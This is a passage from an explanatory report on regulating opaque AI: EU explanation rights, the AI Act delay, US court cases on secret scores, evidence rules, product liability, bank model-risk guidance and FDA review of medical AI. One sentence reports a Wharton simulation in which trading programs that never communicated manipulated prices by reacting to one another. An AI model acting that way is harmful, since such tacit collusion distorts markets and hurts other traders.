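| No missed payment | 640 | Approved |
| Lower card use | 650 | Approved |

The lender can truthfully tell the applicant that the loan would have been approved without the missed payment, or that lower card use would have been enough. If each change counts as one step, the two are equally small, so the search gives no reason to prefer either.

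The better explanation depends on what the applicant wants to do with it. Someone who hopes to reapply next month should hear about card use, because they can pay down a card, but a missed payment stays on file for years. But if the lender recorded the missed payment by mistake, the applicant needs to know that it affected the decision. If the lender mentions only card use, it might never learn of its error, and the applicant might pay off a debt unnecessarily.

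Here the lender could easily give both explanations, and Wachter and colleagues recommended offering several. Longer applications make this harder. With 20 yes-or-no factors, there can be as many as 184,756 smallest combinations of changes that would each secure the loan. Real models will usually have far fewer, but someone still has to choose which to put in the letter. The Court of Justice gave no guidance on how many a firm must provide or how to choose them.

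The lender finds a counterfactual by rerunning the actual model, so a counterfactual that is honestly reported is true of that model. But it covers very little of the model's behaviour. An applicant who learns that lower card use would have secured the loan still does not know whether the model penalises card use more heavily in some postcodes than in others. A national court that takes "procedure and principles" seriously could reasonably ask for a fuller explanation.

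### The AI Act and the 2026 delay

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Some of these systems are safety components in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery or medical devices. Others are used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, recruitment, education and access to public benefits.

Under Article 13, the maker of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover matters such as the system's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it may create risks. They must also describe any technical features that help to explain its output, but only "where applicable". This qualification suggests that the maker of an opaque model can comply by providing good test results and clear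 guidance on interpreting a score, even if the system cannot explain individual outputs.

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of some decisions that a deployer bases on an AI system's output. The system must be a high-risk one listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

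Article 86 is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in that it applies even if a human made the final decision, but it requires a less thorough explanation. A bank might explain that the system gave an applicant 560 points, that its loan officer treated any score below 620 as decisive, and that card use and a missed payment were the main factors. The bank could say all this without reading the model's weights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it would have added little for CK. A patient cannot use it to demand an explanation from a hospital whose AI counts as high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, since such systems come under Annex I, which the article does not cover.

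Article 13 and most other high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Its stated reason is the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Until those standards exist, makers have little guidance on how much transparency Article 13 requires.

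The regulation did not postpone Article 86. It delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. It also amends nothing between Article 77 and Article 95. The amended *Article 113* of the EU AI Act keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and makes no exception for Chapter IX. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, similarly warns companies not to assume that the EU has extended every deadline.

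It is less certain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, do not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. A deployer could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk before then.

A second obstacle is the Act's exemption for existing systems. As amended by the European Parliament and Council, Article 111(2) states that "this Regulation" will apply to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the new dates only if those systems later undergo significant changes in design. Read literally, this would exempt every Annex III system now in use from the whole Act, including Article 86. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Law firms describe the exemption more narrowly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*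 (2026), for example, applies it only to the postponed high-risk requirements, which would leave Article 86 in force. That seems closer to the purpose of the delay, which was to give makers time to meet technical requirements, but the literal wording favours deployers. For now, somebody refused by an automated system has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

### Secret scores in American courts

US federal law has no general equivalent of these European rights. People challenging a score have often had to rely on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds public bodies but not private companies. Two well-known cases had different outcomes.

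Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016), pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, which rated him high-risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge their accuracy because the company that developed COMPAS would not disclose how it calculated them.

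The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that each report must carry a warning to judges that the method is secret and that some studies have raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The decision left most of the burden of secrecy on the defendant, since a written warning gives him no way to find an error.

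Teachers in Houston did better. Their school district used a private company's statistical system to score them on their students' test results, and could dismiss those who scored badly. The company treated its software as a trade secret, and the teachers' expert, who had only limited access to the system, could not reproduce the scores. The district did not check the scores, and it told teachers that it would not promptly correct a mistake, because recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

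In May 2017 a federal court ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could lead to their dismissal. The company could keep its trade secrets, but the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The two sides settled that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

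The cases differ partly because the judge had other reasons for Loomis's sentence, whereas a score could be decisive for a teacher. The Houston court also asked whether anyone could check the calculation as well as the inputs.

Both disputes concerned secrecy, so they reveal less about large neural networks than people sometimes suppose. Disclosure would have let experts recalculate either score. Experts can also rerun an openly available neural network on the same input, and they should get the same output if any random choices are fixed. An opaque but openly available model could therefore do better on the Houston test than a simple secret formula. The teachers could confirm that their scores were calculated correctly, but they still would not know why the model rated them badly.

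### AI output as evidence

A party who wants to use a model's output as evidence at trial has to persuade the judge that the output is reliable. Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence already requires expert witnesses, including those who rely on AI, to have sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. The rule does not clearly apply when no expert testifies, for instance when a police officer who can operate facial recognition software but doesn't know how it works presents a match.

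A proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, the version published for comment in August 2025 would apply the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except the output of simple scientific instruments. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the federal judge Jesse Furman (2026) writes that most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no present need for a rule, but others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

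Furman's committee rewrote the rule in May 2026 to cover "artificial intelligence". The new draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would let the judge rely on other proof only in exceptional circumstances. It would also require reasonable notice to the other side.

The draft's explanatory note says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should in most cases find that the party offering the result has not shown the method to be reliable. This is closer to a refusal of opaque systems than anything in the European rules. But the party can overcome the problem by having an expert explain how the developers trained the system and by showing, for example with validation studies, that it has a low error rate. So even here, evidence from testing can replace an explanation of the mechanism.

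A low error rate can still mislead a jury. Suppose a face-matching program wrongly matches one pair of faces in 100,000. If police search a database of one million people and the culprit is not in it, they should expect about ten false matches. The error rate from the validation study would be correct, yet a match from such a search would be weak evidence on its own. According to the Furman committee's note, judges should consider whether the tests took place in circumstances similar enough to the case, whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and whether the opposing party has had enough information about it. Because nobody can cross-examine a program, the note also suggests that judges warn juries not to assume that machine output is reliable.

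None of this is law, and it may never be, so judges will have to use the existing rules for now. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee took no further action on the draft in May and that its parent committee agreed in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether it needs the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

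### Suing over harm from an AI product

Someone injured by an AI product must prove that something went wrong, and only the maker may have the evidence. The EU has had common rules on liability for defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the new version, Directive 2024/2853, into national law. The directive applies to products that go on the market after that date and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product.

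A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. An opaque model can make the defect and its causal link to the damage very hard to prove, so the directive eases the burden in several steps. A hypothetical example is a robot lawnmower that uses a neural network to recognise obstacles and injures a child.

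1. If the family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the mower's logs and test results.
2. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court must presume that the mower was defective. The same applies if the family shows that the mower broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
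3. The manufacturer may disclose everything and still leave the family unable to show why the network failed to recognise the child. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. They might do this by showing that the same model of mower often fails to stop for child-sized dummies. The court must then presume the part that the family could not fully prove.
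4. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The preamble makes clear that the legislators had machine learning in mind, among other technologies. Claimants don't have to explain an AI system's characteristics, or how these make their case harder to prove. Once they have shown that a defect is likely, the manufacturer needs evidence that the mower was safe or that something else caused the injury, and can't rebut the presumption by saying it doesn't know why the mower acted as it did.

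Opacity may still help the manufacturer with one defence. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although countries can restrict this defence. It might argue that nobody could have found the flaw by studying the network's weights. This argument should fail if ordinary testing would have exposed the flaw, because testing can reveal a defect that nobody can explain. The defence is more plausible for a rare failure that no reasonable set of tests would have caught. The 2026 delay to the AI Act probably helps manufacturers too, because claimants cannot use a breach of the high-risk requirements to obtain the presumption in the second step until those requirements apply.

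The directive would not help CK. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not a refused contract or money lost in a bad trade. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates this gap with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses their money, and JPMorgan makes customers bear such losses. People who suffer purely financial harm must rely on their contract, on national negligence rules or, if the firm broke data protection law, on the GDPR's right to compensation.

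A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped with some of these claims. It would have let courts presume, in certain cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants new legislation, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament is split over reviving such rules. Until they are revived, a person who loses money because of a faulty AI decision will usually have to prove fault, even if nobody can explain what the model did.

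## How banks check models they cannot fully explain

A bank has to worry about every decision its credit model makes, not only the one a refused borrower asks about. If the model is wrong in the same way for 100,000 customers, the losses can threaten the bank. US supervisors call this "model risk", and since 2011 they have given banks detailed guidance on checking their models for it. Amodei claims that opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes finance, and a fair test of that claim is how well these checks work on an opaque model.

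### Four checks on a credit model

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, divided validation into an evaluation of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. It also called for "effective challenge" throughout, which means criticism by objective people who understand the model and have enough influence to get it changed. Suppose a bank has trained a neural network to predict which credit card customers will default within a year.

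The validators first check conceptual soundness, which means whether the model's design makes sense. With a scorecard, they can read through the list of factors and query any that look wrong, such as one that gives customers points for missing payments. The network has no such list, but the validators can still examine its training data, ask why the developers chose each input, and change one input at a time to see whether the predicted risk moves in a sensible direction. When dozens of inputs interact, however, they can test only a tiny share of the combinations.

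Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened, preferably over a period that the developers did not use. If the network gives each of 10,000 customers a 2 percent risk of default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If defaults were independent of one another, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so 260 defaults would be more than four standard deviations above the expected number. In practice, a recession pushes many people into default together, so the validators would have to work out whether the extra defaults reflected a flaw in the model or a bad economy. Running a simpler model on the same customers would help. If that model underestimated defaults by a similar amount, the economy is the more likely explanation.

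Defaults take months to appear, so for ongoing monitoring banks also watch whether their customers are changing. A common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of customers in group i when the bank built the model, and aᵢ is the share now. If the self-employed have gone from 10 to 30 percent of customers, the index is about 0.27. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 calls for investigation. A high index shows that the bank is using the model on a different mix of customers, but it can't show that the model is wrong.

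Opacity hinders the assessment of conceptual soundness far more than the other checks, since a bank can count defaults without interpreting a network's weights. It also makes effective challenge harder, because a critic who cannot point to a faulty step has to argue from results. The developer can always reply, sometimes correctly, that the network has found a pattern people miss.

The best argument for wanting banks to understand their models as well as test them is that the data may not include a recession. SR 11-7 warned that estimates of risk can become too optimistic when the economy is doing well. A network trained on ten good years could pass every back-test and then fail in the next recession. A validator who can read the model may notice that nothing in it responds to unemployment. If the model is opaque, the validator has to think of testing it on recession conditions, and even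 then has little evidence about whether its output is right.

### What US supervisors changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps all four checks but gives banks more freedom in how they do them.

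| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Assess the design and the evidence for the methods and variables | Evaluating theory may matter for some models; other assessments may be "more practical" for others |
| Benchmarking against other models | A tool for ongoing monitoring | Also a possible alternative to evaluating theory |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
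| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

The change to conceptual soundness matters most for opaque models. The new text gives "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as examples of more practical assessments. It does not define interpretability measures, but they presumably include methods such as SHAP, which divides a model's score among the inputs. A bank can therefore validate a neural network without a theory of why it works.

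Benchmarking a complex model against a simpler one is a limited check. A bank gains from the complex model only where the two models' predictions differ, and in those cases the comparison cannot show which is right, so the bank has to wait for outcomes.

SR 26-2 is also not enforceable on its own. Failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. Supervisors expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

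Footnote 3 excludes generative AI, which includes large language models, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. The agencies excluded these models as "novel and rapidly evolving". A neural network that only predicts defaults remains in scope, so the exclusion doesn't cover all opaque models. Banks must rely on their own risk management to decide what controls a language model needs. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out such concerns themselves.

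The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies would request information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. The notice does not mention explainability, so it is unclear what the agencies will ask about it. Troutman's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes an earlier request, which covered risk management and barriers to adopting AI.

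Bank examiners were already asking about AI during routine visits by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI, which it now calls "super intelligence" following an executive order. Under the framework, examiners may classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. For example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

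Explainability is one of nine factors that a bank might consider when it rates a use of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Others include whether the bank can reverse a decision and what data the system can access. The OCC recognises that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach of the law, but its framework imposes no new requirements. Supervisors therefore do not ban US banks from using opaque language models for credit decisions, though a bank must still be able to tell refused borrowers why it refused them.

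### What older guidance takes for granted

Guidance on banks' models seldom mentions explainability, but much of it assumes that somebody at the bank can follow the model. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Under many of the guidelines, directors should understand models well enough to challenge them. Developers have to document a model's theory and logic, and under the US guidance then in force, staff who used a model had to be able to question its assumptions when the output looked wrong.

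The guidelines also call for stricter checks on riskier models, and complexity is one thing that makes a model risky. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that, somewhat ironically, explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it.

These assumptions hold even less well for large language models. Their answers vary from run to run, so a validator may be unable to reproduce a result. Their developers disclose little about the training data, which a validator would normally want to examine. The validator cannot rely on explanation methods, or on a model's own account of its reasoning, to make up for these problems. Vendors may also update a model while the bank is using it, and it is unclear how large an update has to be before the bank must validate the model again.

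For some uses, testing is harder too. The Monetary Authority of Singapore observed in 2024 that banks may struggle to find ready-made correct answers for testing generative AI. A bank can eventually check a default model's predictions against which borrowers defaulted, but it has no similar record for checking a summary of a 200-page loan agreement. Staff have to read a sample of agreements and decide what each summary should have contained, which is slow, and experts will sometimes disagree. This makes it hard to replace explanation with testing, because the models that are hardest to explain are often also the hardest to test.

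Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want supervisors to adjust the rules rather than prohibit opaque models. They suggest requiring more explanation for riskier uses, and several explanation methods for a complex model, since one may not be enough. Supervisors could also require developers to show how much better a complex model performs than a simpler one. This would partly address Rudin's complaint that people use black boxes where a readable model would work as well.

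Their boldest proposal is to waive the explainability standard for a model that falls somewhat short of it but performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the bank would have to accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic shutdown in extreme conditions. The waiver would suit a network that predicts defaults, because the bank can measure how much better it performs, but would be hard to apply to a language model used for tasks with no agreed right answers.

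They treat the calculation of regulatory capital separately, because an error there can leave a bank without enough money to absorb its losses. One option is to allow opaque models only for some kinds of risk. Another is a stricter "output floor". Under the international Basel III rules, a bank's own models may not reduce its risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its required capital, below 72.5 percent of what the standard formulas give. Suppose the standard formulas give 100 billion and an opaque model gives 60 billion:

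| Floor | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 billion | 4.8 billion |
| 72.5 percent (Basel III) | 72.5 billion | 5.8 billion |
| 85 percent (invented stricter floor) | 85 billion | 6.8 billion |

A floor limits how far an error can reduce the bank's capital, even if nobody ever finds the error. But the floor treats accurate and mistaken low estimates the same way, so a bank has less reason to build a better model.

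Supervisors differ most over models that banks buy. Under the UAE central bank's 2022 standards, a bank must not consider a vendor's model fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. Read strictly, this would exclude every commercial language model. Japan's supervisor accepts that banks may have to validate vendors' models using the best information available. SR 26-2 is closer to Japan's position. It advises banks to develop an understanding of a vendor's design and data, but recognises that they may not receive the code.

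The general principles for model risk set by the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, count poor explainability as a source of complexity. Banks and insurers told the regulator in late 2025 that they saw no immediate need for rules specific to AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). In April 2026 the Bank of England said its AI Consortium, a forum with industry, was studying topics including explainability and the spread of AI into credit risk assessment and trading.

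### What banks use, and why they hold back

There is evidence that opacity slows banks' adoption of AI. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that banks are cautious about using AI for critical business, and cite an industry survey in which explainability was the issue that firms and regulators discussed most. Energy Risk's *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability* calls explainability one of the biggest hurdles to banks' adoption of language models. In that article, Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, suggests that banks and regulators should focus more on explaining decisions. Yet banks may already use some opaque models in their most closely supervised work. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate regulatory capital for credit risk, although its models may be easier to interpret than a language model.

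The newest large survey of supervised firms is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank of England conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority and published on 26 October. It found that 86 percent of firms had adopted AI, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 on a Financial Times article, adds that 80 percent of firms had deployed AI agents but only 2 percent gave them much autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

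Banks use important AI systems that they do not understand well. Vendors supply 53 percent of the AI systems that firms consider most important, a figure also reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Only 24 percent of firms claimed to know these vendor systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the vendors' own assurances. The numbers are rough, because only about 100 firms completed the whole survey and they assessed themselves. Still, they suggest that a lack of understanding is not enough to keep AI out of important work.

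A 2024 survey of 118 firms showed the same pattern. Three quarters used AI, and nearly half of those had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Vendors supplied a third of all uses of AI, up from 17 percent in 2022, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. That third is not directly comparable with the 53 percent for 2026, which covers only the most important systems. Much of this ignorance comes from secrecy, and vendors could reduce it by disclosing more about their data and tests. The surveys do not separate the effects of secrecy from the opacity that would remain after full disclosure.

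Firms also have other reasons to hold back from using AI. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms ranked data protection as the largest regulatory constraint and the safety, security and robustness of models as the largest non-regulatory one. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes a more recent global survey in which the persistent obstacles were poor data, old computer systems and a shortage of skilled staff. Lack of explainability was among the top-ranked risks, along with privacy, bias, hallucinations (confident false statements) and unreliability.

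Banks would still face other problems with AI models even if researchers could fully explain them. Data protection law could stop a bank from sending customers' records to a vendor, replacing old computer systems would cost as much as before, and a vendor's faulty update could disrupt many banks at once. Explanations would probably help developers find the causes of errors, but a model that misread one contract in 50 would be too unreliable for some jobs until somebody fixed it.

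Some worries about AI trading would also remain. In a simulation by researchers at the Wharton School, trading programs that never communicated could manipulate prices because each kept responding to what the others did. Programs that follow similar signals may also all sell at once and worsen a fall in prices. A bank could understand its own program perfectly and still not foresee either outcome, because both depend on other firms' programs.

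## How regulators approve medical AI whose reasoning cannot be inspected

Errors in medical products can harm patients, so governments check many of these products before they go on sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does these checks and regulates some software as a medical device. It has authorised more than 1,600 devices that use AI. Its reviews rely mainly on tests and on comparison with existing products, and a developer does not have to explain how its model reaches each output.

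### Which software needs authorisation

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises doctors from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the agency last revised in January, explains the four tests that such software must pass:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
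2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single lab results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, and does not replace the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Software that fails any of these tests remains a device. If doctors cannot review the basis of a tool's advice, the FDA therefore oversees the tool, which usually includes a review before sale, but the law does not ban it.

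Advice from software can count as reviewable even if the doctor cannot follow the calculation behind it. The FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, list the information it uses, describe in plain language how they built and validated it, and point out anything missing from a patient's data. The description of the method can be fairly general, as long as it suits the software's users.

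The FDA gives two examples of programs that differ mainly in what they show the doctor. One ranks chemotherapy drugs and the other ranks treatments for depression, both by analysing a database of clinical studies. The chemotherapy program is not regulated as a device because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program does neither, so it is regulated as a device. Its developer could change that by disclosing more, so the obstacle is the undisclosed information rather than the program's complexity.

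In another example, closer to an opaque model, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The FDA would regulate it because the doctor does not know which parts of the medical record it uses, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced its advice. The developer could easily disclose the algorithm's inputs and test data. If the algorithm is a neural network, the developer would probably need a post-hoc method such as SHAP to identify the influential variables, and the guidance sets no standard for how accurately the resulting explanation must reflect the model. A plausible but inaccurate explanation might therefore help an opaque tool avoid review.

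Many medical AI tools are regulated as devices whether or not their reasoning can be inspected. Software that analyses X-rays is a device, however simple it is, because the exemption for some decision-support software doesn't cover image analysis. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device even if a nurse could do its arithmetic by hand, because nobody has time to review the basis of an urgent warning. The FDA also worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure.

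The January guidance also relaxed the rules for software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. STAT's opinion article *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) warned that many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. If so, patients will depend on doctors to check the advice, which busy doctors may not do.

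### What a review involves

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in the middle one and reach the market through a process called 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The developer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in its intended use, technology and performance.

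A hypothetical program looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its developer specifies the intended use, moving suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's queue, and then tests the program on 500 scans that experts have already read. The program flags 190 of the 200 scans that show bleeding (95 percent sensitivity) and correctly leaves 285 of the other 300 unflagged (95 percent specificity). Finally, the developer compares these results with those of a similar program that the FDA has already cleared. None of these steps requires anyone to interpret the program's weights.

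The intended use determines whether such results are good enough. If 20 of every 1,000 emergency scans show bleeding, the program will flag 19 of them and 49 of the 980 scans without bleeding. Only 28 percent of its alarms will be correct. That is acceptable for deciding which scans a radiologist reads first, since the radiologist will read them all, but far too low for deciding whether to operate.

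Other routes to market are more demanding than 510(k). A device with no existing equivalent can go through the De Novo process if its risk is low or moderate, and high-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Few AI devices take either route. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that the FDA's list contained 1,614 AI devices in September 2026. Of these, 1,553 went through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the total.

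These figures show that opacity alone does not keep AI out of medicine, because many of the devices use neural networks. But most of the devices do one narrow job, such as finding one type of abnormality in one kind of scan, so they are weaker evidence about large general-purpose models.

The public can see little of the evidence behind these decisions. *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* examined the public summaries for 1,016 devices. Only 56 percent described the AI in more than generic terms, for example by mentioning deep learning, and 16 percent gave no details about it at all. Fewer than one in five referred to a prospective study, which follows patients from the start of the study instead of using old records. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) cites an earlier review of 691 devices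 in which only 1.6 percent reported data from a randomised trial and fewer than 1 percent reported patients' health outcomes.

The FDA sees more than it publishes, so information missing from a public summary may still have been reviewed. But hospitals choosing a product have to rely largely on these summaries and on what the vendor tells them. Without details of the test patients, a hospital cannot judge whether the results apply to its own patients. Vendors and the FDA could fix this by publishing more, without any advance in interpretability.

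### An insulin app with a language model

Mesko writes that none of the 1,614 devices uses generative AI or a large language model. A US health department spokesperson also told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a device enabled by generative AI. But according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, the company UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared its software. UpDoc describes it as the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models.

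On 23 December 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc's software for managing insulin in adults with type 2 diabetes (application K253281). Patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by typing or talking to the app, which then tells them how much insulin to take. Their doctor sets the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for adjusting the dose. No single adjustment can exceed 20 percent unless the doctor decides otherwise. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

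UpDoc's clearance documents never mention AI or language models. They treat conversation as a way of entering data and compare UpDoc with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator that patients use with a keypad. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that a fixed algorithm sets the dose and the language model only handles the conversation. The FDA also agreed in advance to certain future changes, provided they preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", according to its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*.

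According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, the FDA compiles its list of AI devices from AI-related terms in public summaries and from device classifications. The list can therefore miss a device whose summary contains no such terms. In an earlier paper, the FDA defined a generative AI device as one in which the generative model is "integral", and its officials may not think UpDoc's model meets that definition. So the FDA has apparently cleared a product that contains a language model, but none in which a language model makes the medical decision.

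The design resembles a lender's use of a language model to fill in the fields of a scorecard, and it has the same weakness. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, says the main risk is that the model passes on the wrong facts. If a patient says "one hundred and fifteen" and the model records 150, the algorithm will correctly calculate a dose, but for the wrong blood sugar level. UpDoc tested the software, its cybersecurity and whether patients and doctors could use it safely, but the FDA's documents report no clinical testing.

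### Examining AI as if it were a doctor

The FDA has not decided how to review devices that use a language model to give medical advice. In August 2026 it asked for ideas in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not guidance and does not change policy.

The FDA seems less troubled by opacity than by unpredictability. In its earlier paper, the agency described other AI models as reproducible "even if not fully explainable". A program that reads brain scans gets one type of input and gives one of a few outputs. A chatbot can receive any question in any wording and may answer it differently each time, so developers can test only a tiny share of the possible conversations.

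Medical schools face a similar problem, since they cannot test a student on every patient they might meet. They use exams and supervised practice instead, and the FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment along the same lines. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes how it might work:

1. The developer places each function on a grid, according to how independently it acts and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. Suggesting a cream for poison ivy is low-risk. Telling a patient how to adjust their insulin is high-risk, even though the software only gives information.
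2. The finished product, and not just the underlying model, takes a set of standard tests. They cover ten areas, including medical knowledge, arithmetic, consistency and knowing when to call for help. A chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency department would do badly, as would one that misses a heart attack.
3. The developer confirms the results under more realistic conditions, using one or more of five methods. These range from running the software on old patient records to a prospective study. In between is "shadow deployment", where the software runs in a hospital but the staff do not see its output.
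4. After launch, the developer repeats the tests and clinicians review samples of real conversations.

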